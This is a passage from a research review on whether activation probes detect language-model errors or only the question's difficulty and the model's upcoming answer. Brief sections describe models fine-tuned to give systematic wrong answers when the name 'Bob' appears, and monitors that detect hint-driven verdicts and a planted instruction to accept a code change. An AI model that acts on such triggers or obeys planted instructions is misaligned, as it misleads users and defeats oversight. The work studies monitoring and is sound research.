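### The next mention and the final answer

A model reasoning about whether 91 is prime might write "91 looks prime, but 7 × 13 is 91." A probe at the token before "prime" could be reading the next word, the final answer "no", or both.

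*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two by fitting the same kind of probe to two targets at the same position. Its main test uses synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. The researchers kept only solutions that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one and still ended in the right answer. They read the activations at the token just before the first wrong candidate. One probe predicted *M*, the wrong candidate about to appear, and the other predicted *F*, the final answer.

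The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right one would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. The paper uses that stricter figure for *M* and compares how far each probe beats its own chance level:

$\Delta = [\text{Acc}(M) - \text{chance}_M] - [\text{Acc}(F) - \text{chance}_F]$

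| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

These are accuracies on 353 and 308 puzzles. The probes could easily tell which candidate the model was about to mention but could barely predict the final answer, if at all. The final answer became readable once the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

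A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the final answer. To check, the researchers added a vector representing the right candidate to Qwen's activations. This raised the probe's final-answer accuracy from 0.221 to 0.975 at full strength, and to 0.317 at a tenth of that strength. So the probe would have detected a fairly faint signal of that kind, though the model might store its final answer in some other form.

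The same paper includes a counterexample, in which Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each probe could use all the text up to the current token. One predicted the next option the model would mention and the other predicted its final answer, and the researchers compared them wherever those two differed. At layer 22, the next-mention probe scored 0.230 above a baseline of always guessing the most common letter, and the final-answer probe scored 0.628 above it. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 0.402 above its baseline.

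This counterexample is the more worrying result for error probes. Unlike the main test, it includes questions the model got wrong. On those 102 questions, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The researchers had trained it to predict the model's answer, so it worked as intended, but an error probe could use the same information.

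The two experiments differ in model, task, read position and type of probe. The researchers tried to run two models on both tasks under the same conditions, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the synthetic puzzles, so it is still unclear why the order reversed.

### Whether question-only probes detect difficulty

At the end of the question, the model hasn't made a mistake yet, so a probe that reads the activations there can only predict whether it will make one. The obvious way to do that is to estimate how hard the question is for that model.

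Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted a difference of means to the last token of TriviaQA questions, using six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They then tested it on other kinds of question without refitting. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the question text from a separate model, which had no access to the activations of the model being tested. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models:

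| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K math problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models, and a version of the baseline with boosted decision trees beat it for all six. The probe's score on its own dataset is therefore no evidence that it detects anything beyond the question. Its transfer to other datasets is better evidence, because it beat the text baseline on people, cities and simple arithmetic for every model, and on Olympic medals for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B.

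The failure on mathematics applies to GSM8K's multi-step word problems, not to simple sums such as 5 plus 2. It is partly a failure of transfer, because a probe fitted to GSM8K was 65% to 67% accurate, while the TriviaQA probe was about 50% accurate. The activations therefore contained some information about success on those problems.

Error probes may transfer between factual datasets because they detect the model's familiarity with the subject. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne also scored very high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The score probably reflected the model's familiarity with Milne, but it didn't reveal the mistake.

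Part of the probe's measured performance may also come from detecting the answer itself. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and those questions tended to have the lowest probe scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, so a probe performs better if it detects that the model is about to say "I don't know". Evaluating the probe only on attempted answers would remove this advantage.

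*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) found weaker transfer. The probes read one layer of Gemma-3-4B at the last prompt token, on nine medical datasets and five reading-comprehension datasets. Probes trained on one medical dataset had an average AUROC of 0.624 on new questions from that dataset and 0.558 on the other eight. For reading comprehension, the averages were 0.759 on the same dataset and 0.709 on the others. Probes trained on one task and tested on the other performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.489.

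Training on several datasets at once helped. Probes trained on all but one of the medical datasets had an average AUROC of 0.627 on the one left out, and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 vector entries raised this to as much as 0.689. But 250 random entries gave 0.678, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights to fit. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.582 on the medical questions, too close to the full probe's 0.627 to establish a difference. On reading comprehension, the full probe reached 0.763 and the word-frequency classifier only 0.547.

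Jafar and colleagues scored each dataset separately and then averaged the scores. This matters because the model's error rate on the medical test questions ranged from 6.2% to 71.5% across datasets. If the medical datasets were pooled, a predictor that knew only which dataset a question came from would score 0.80 by the formula for the highest attainable AUROC, which is higher than any of their averages for medical questions.

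Differences between topics can have the same effect within one dataset. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the question. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder scored 0.826 and a probe on the model's activations scored 0.888. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the encoder's score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703.

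Seo and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That assumes the question's and the model's contributions to AUROC are additive, which they may not be. Still, the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 after the split by subject, so it doesn't seem to depend on subject area alone.

You can also directly remove a known sign of difficulty, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) regresses each vector entry on prompt length before fitting its probe, and reports how well prompt length alone predicts correctness.

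A probe that detects difficulty can still be useful, for example to send hard questions to a stronger model, but it shouldn't be described as detecting errors.

### Early in the reasoning

Once the model has started writing, different sampled answers to the same question have different activations, so you can compare them with the question held fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The questions give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The author, Jan Kirin, averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and kept only answers in which an automatic check found no conclusion stated in those 48 tokens.

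The error probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. To test whether the model's upcoming answer could be read at this point, Kirin trained another probe to predict which of the three options the model would choose. On 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, this probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option only 17.4% of the time. It had learned to predict the correct option, even though its training labels were the model's answers. About 88% of those answers were correct, so the model's choice and the correct option were usually the same in training.

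Pairs of answers to the same question give a stricter test, because the correct option is the same for both. Across 214 pairs that ended in different options, the option probe matched each answer to its own option 54% of the time (interval 47% to 61%), which is consistent with guessing. In the same data, the error probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 68% of 209 pairs. Answer reading would hardly explain the error probe's result if a probe trained to predict the answer can barely do so. However, the option probe had few wrong answers to learn from, so it may have missed a weak signal.

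Difficulty explains more of the result. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that combined token probabilities with features such as the length of the proof scored 0.681, and the activations scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the interval for the improvement over the baseline was −0.006 to 0.109. When the probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, where difficulty can't help, it ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

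Kirin then looked at when each answer reached its conclusion. In 78% of the second set's 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may mostly be detecting early conclusions. A classifier given only the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did about as well within questions, so detecting early conclusions might not require the activations. On grade-school math problems, where wrong answers didn't tend to finish first, the probe ranked only 53% of same-question pairs correctly, which is also consistent with guessing.

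## What error probes still detect after these controls

Some probes detect more than the model's answer, but researchers disagree about how much more. They also disagree about whether a probe is needed to detect it, because the model's output probabilities often contain much of the same information. The most useful studies vary the correct answer, control for the answer the model gave, and compare the probe with the output probabilities, but few studies do all three.

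### A correct verdict behind a misplaced threshold

The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues comes closest. In it, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although only half of the conclusions followed from their premises. The researchers then tried to predict validity from the margin, which is the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" logits, and from a linear probe on its activations. They always tested the probe on logical structures it had not seen in training, and they repeated the comparison on larger models:

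| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when forced to pick "yes" or "no" | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

On the smallest model, the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero, the point where the answer would change to "no", for all 1,200 conclusions. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations above. So the output already contained most of what the probe found, but the model's answers didn't show it because the threshold was misplaced. When the researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the other, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they brought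 the average margin back to about zero.

A new threshold can't fix every failure. When arbitrary letters replaced "yes" and "no", the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, so it ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards. This is another reason to compare accuracy with and without a code if you randomize the answer symbols.

The probe's lead on the smallest model also comes partly from cues other than logic. Of the 600 invalid conclusions, 527 reversed a statement, for example by adding "not", which can make a sentence less plausible by itself. A probe given only the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one that was also given the premises. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. On a small set of these, the AUROC was 0.592 with the conclusion alone and 0.915 with the full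 input.

To remove plausibility altogether, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The smallest model again always answered "yes". For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For longer paths, they scored only 0.538 and 0.581, presumably because the model couldn't keep track of the ant.

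The 4B model is a better test of error detection because it gave both answers. It got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong. A probe that read only the model's answer would be wrong on all 82, but the validity probe was right on 52 of them (63%). The validity probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it was wrong on about 30 of the conclusions that the model judged correctly. Flagging every answer the probe disagreed with would therefore catch 52 errors and raise about 30 false alarms.

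Flagging answers with a margin close to zero might catch many of the same errors. The AUROCs in the table don't show whether it would, because they measure how well the margin and the probe predict validity, not error.

### Models whose answers depart from the truth

Earlier work separated truth from output by training models to give wrong answers on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

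Probes fitted on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, could have learned either. On Bob prompts, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Jayabahu's probes fitted on ally trials later showed a similar change with depth, which disappeared when the fit included both kinds of trial.

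Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose score above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. With this rule, their best probe, trained on easy Alice questions, predicted the truth on hard Bob questions with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one fitted to the truth on Alice prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three-quarters of the difference. When they didn't restrict training to easy questions, the share recovered was 89%.

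These models had to keep the correct answer available because their training required them to give it whenever "Alice" appeared. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, it may never have worked out the right answer.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary mistakes. The researchers asked seven models how many words were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items, and the models got between 30% and 89% of 520 lists right. They fitted one linear regression to predict the true count from the last layer's activations and another to predict the count the model gave. On the lists that a model got wrong, the first regression recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common true count. The second recovered the model's own count 40% to 76% of the time.

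A probe that read only the model's answer could not do this, because it would get the true count wrong on every one of those lists. You could also turn the first regression into an error detector by comparing the count it predicts with the number the model writes. Based on the published figures for Qwen2.5-32B, this would catch at least 131 of 154 errors and raise about 17 false alarms.

Tokenization may partly explain the low scores for the model's own count. Qwen and Gemma write 11 as two tokens, one per digit, so their first token is "1" for any count from 10 to 15. A probe just before the answer therefore has to predict the second digit one step before the model chooses it. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 write such numbers as a single token, and their own counts were the easiest to decode.

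The high scores for the true count could also come from the length of the prompt. The lists used common words, which are one token each in the researchers' examples, so every extra item makes the prompt one token longer. Lists of longer words would separate the count from the prompt length, but Ait Hou and colleagues tested their probe on other kinds of list for only one model.

The study didn't compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, but one measurement suggests that some of the signal reaches the output. On lists of 11 items, once Qwen2.5-32B had written the first "1", it gave the wrong next digit, "2", a probability of 89% and the correct one, "1", a probability of 11%. Having the model write out the items before counting them is an easier fix than probing, and it removed nearly all the errors in the three models where it was tried.

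### Answers the model repeats with confidence

A probe would be most useful on mistakes that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for these in financial questions, where a model has to calculate a number from a company's filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On the benchmark FinQA, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. The table gives AUROCs for detecting them:

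| Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output signals are token probabilities and the probability that the model calls its own answer true. The probe on the answer, which averages activations over everything the model wrote, beat the best output signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and all three intervals excluded zero. On a second benchmark, TAT-QA, it led by 0.06 to 0.12, but the samples contained only 44 to 74 wrong answers and two of the three intervals included zero.

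Keeping only unanimous answers removes much of the variation in the model's confidence, so the output signals are bound to do badly. Across all FinQA answers, the probe's lead over the combined signals was only 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05 for the three models. Still, the unanimous answers are the ones a confidence filter would let through, so the probe's larger lead on them matters if you already use such a filter.

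The probe before the answer has access only to the question, yet it keeps most of the advantage. Like other question-only probes, it may mainly detect which questions the model tends to get wrong. Wang didn't fit a baseline on the question's text, but did run the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That probe had an AUROC of 0.625 on a pilot set, so superficial features of the text alone can predict errors to some extent.

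Also reading the answer added 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and made no clear difference for Llama. These differences are a better estimate of what the probe learns from the answer itself, but they could partly reflect the answer's length or wording, since Wang didn't test a detector that reads the text. Removing refusals changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01 for Qwen and Gemma and less for Llama, so refusals don't explain the lead.

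The probe's lead over the combined output signals was largest on two kinds of error. When the model found the right numbers but calculated the wrong result, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 and the output signals scored 0.50 to 0.56. When only the sign was wrong, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61. A baseline given only the final number would be useful for the sign errors, because a probe that averages over the answer's tokens can easily pick up a minus sign.

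Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's FinQA answers that the probe rated most suspicious would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for the combined output signals. But the probe would need retraining for each task. Moving it from one benchmark to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually did worse than the output signals.

### The 0.95 score on written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a much larger lead for their probe. They trained it on the last token of written solutions to 100 math problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.721 for the model's probability of judging its answer correct and 0.676 for the probability it gave the solution text. The correct answers varied across problems, so the probe can't have reached this score by recognizing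 a single correct answer.

On the first step of the solution, the paper reports a score of 0.787 for the probe and 0.59 for a classifier trained on the text. The text classifier saw only the words of that step, but the activations could also carry information from the question, so the gap of 0.20 may partly reflect how hard each problem was. The paper has no text baseline for the complete solutions used for the 0.953 result.

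Unfinished solutions could explain much of that score. The researchers list a limit of 512 tokens for written reasoning, and a solution cut off before giving an answer would count as wrong. Its last token would also look different from that of a finished solution. The reported accuracies make this explanation more plausible, because Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 53%. The 72B model also had the highest probe score in cross-validation, 0.977. A baseline that only checked whether the solution reached its answer line would show how much of the score unfinished solutions explain.

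The signal was much weaker when Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Across four models, the average probe scores of the two groups differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. Each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems.

The probe was also little help in choosing between solutions. With 12 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 56% when one was picked at random, 62% when the probe chose and 75% with a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe's choice was slightly worse than a random one. Orgad and colleagues had more success with the same idea, but they used a different model and read the activations at the exact answer.

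### Whether the probe needs the model's own activations

Researchers can also estimate what a probe learns about a model's mistakes by giving it a different model's activations. If the probe predicts those mistakes just as well, it is probably detecting something about the question.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) studied three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the question's last token from either that model or another. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage, apart from a small one for Gemma-2-9B on factual questions.

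The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. This helps a probe on another model's activations, because signs that the other model will succeed also predict success for the target model. The researchers therefore scored the same probes on only the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On these questions, probes on the target model's own activations beat probes on the best other model's activations by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, across the three factual datasets. They had no advantage on math.

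Even the factual advantage may be overstated. On every question in this subset, the target fails if the other model succeeds. A probe that picks up the other model's success therefore makes the wrong prediction about the target, which lowers the probe's score and widens the gap. Activations would still contain information specific to each model, but less than the gap suggests.

Much of what the probes still detect could be the model's familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its nouns and names, probes on the target model's activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. All these probes read only the question, and the researchers didn't use the model's output probabilities as a baseline.

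In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed only the context in which it processed the text. They tested for whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer, not whether the answer was wrong. They showed four models personal stories, added a hint about whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted verdict. They then used a monitor, a few extra trained weights switched on after the conversation, which had to predict whether the verdict would have been different without the hint.

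Monitors that read the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while those that read a replay of the same text, either in a different chat format or after an added system prompt, had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97. The original activations beat the best replay by at most 0.014. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts, which requires no training, scored 0.92 to 0.96. It did worse, by up to 0.275, on stories where rewording changed the verdict the model gave without a hint. The original activations often had a larger advantage on those stories.

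The high scores in this task may partly come from the model's answer. The hints sometimes favored one verdict and sometimes the other. If a model usually says the writer is in the wrong, a "not in the wrong" answer to a hinted prompt is more likely to be a changed answer, so the verdict alone helps predict the label. All the monitors could use this shortcut, so it doesn't obviously favor the original activations over the replays.

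In a second task, Oldfield and colleagues planted an instruction telling the model to accept a proposed code change, and kept only the cases where the model accepted it. The answer is the same in all of these cases, so a probe can't score well by reading it. For Qwen3-14B, the original activations scored 0.94, the best replay 0.93 and the log-probability gap only 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the log-probability gap scored 0.82 and the original activations 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

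### How large the remaining signal is

The studies that compared a probe with the model's own probabilities give very different answers, and they also differ in their controls:

| Study | Emitted answer controlled? | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues, logic | Always "yes" on the smallest model | 0.008 to 0.076 |
| Wang, all FinQA answers | No | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Wang, unanimous FinQA answers | No, but refusals made little difference | 0.11 to 0.16 |
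| Yuan and colleagues, one model | No | 0.23 |

Wang's leads are measured against the combined output signals. The correct answer varied in all four rows, but the largest lead comes from the study where unfinished solutions offer the most obvious alternative explanation.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the logits. This fits their logic task well, but the probes' leads on the larger models were small partly because there was little room to improve. A probe can beat a margin that scores 0.979 by at most 0.021, and the 4B probe gained about half of that. Their tasks were also synthetic, and each question had a one-word answer whose probability is easy to measure. A calculation from a financial report takes many tokens, and their probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. Wang's results suggest that a probe could add more there, although question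 difficulty could also explain those results.

### Whether the model registers its errors

Decoding the correct answer from a model's activations doesn't show that the model has noticed its error. In the logic and counting experiments, the probes decoded whether a conclusion was valid or how many items were in a list. You can find the error by comparing the probe's output with the model's answer, but those experiments don't show that the model makes this comparison.

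Interventions could provide stronger evidence. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward layer at a time. In held-out tests, this corrected 20% to 25% of two Qwen models' errors on lists with 11, 13 or 15 items, but only 5.5% of Gemma's. So in Qwen, a late layer seems to help push the answer away from the correct count. On a broader set of lists, however, the change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so it isn't a usable repair.

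Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve the model's reasoning. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised accuracy by four percentage points at most, and asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by three points. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced one model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's reasoning but has no causal role in it.

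That conclusion is too strong for these experiments. Activations taken from one text can disrupt a model that is writing another, whether or not they carry an error signal. Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the 7B model sometimes solved, though there were very few of these. A model could also detect an error without being able to correct it.

Goel and colleagues' probe detected inserted errors almost perfectly, but its scores didn't predict whether those errors would make the model fail. In Lu's conflict cases, directions fitted to correctness tended to follow the model's own verdict on its answer, which is wrong when the model endorses a mistake.
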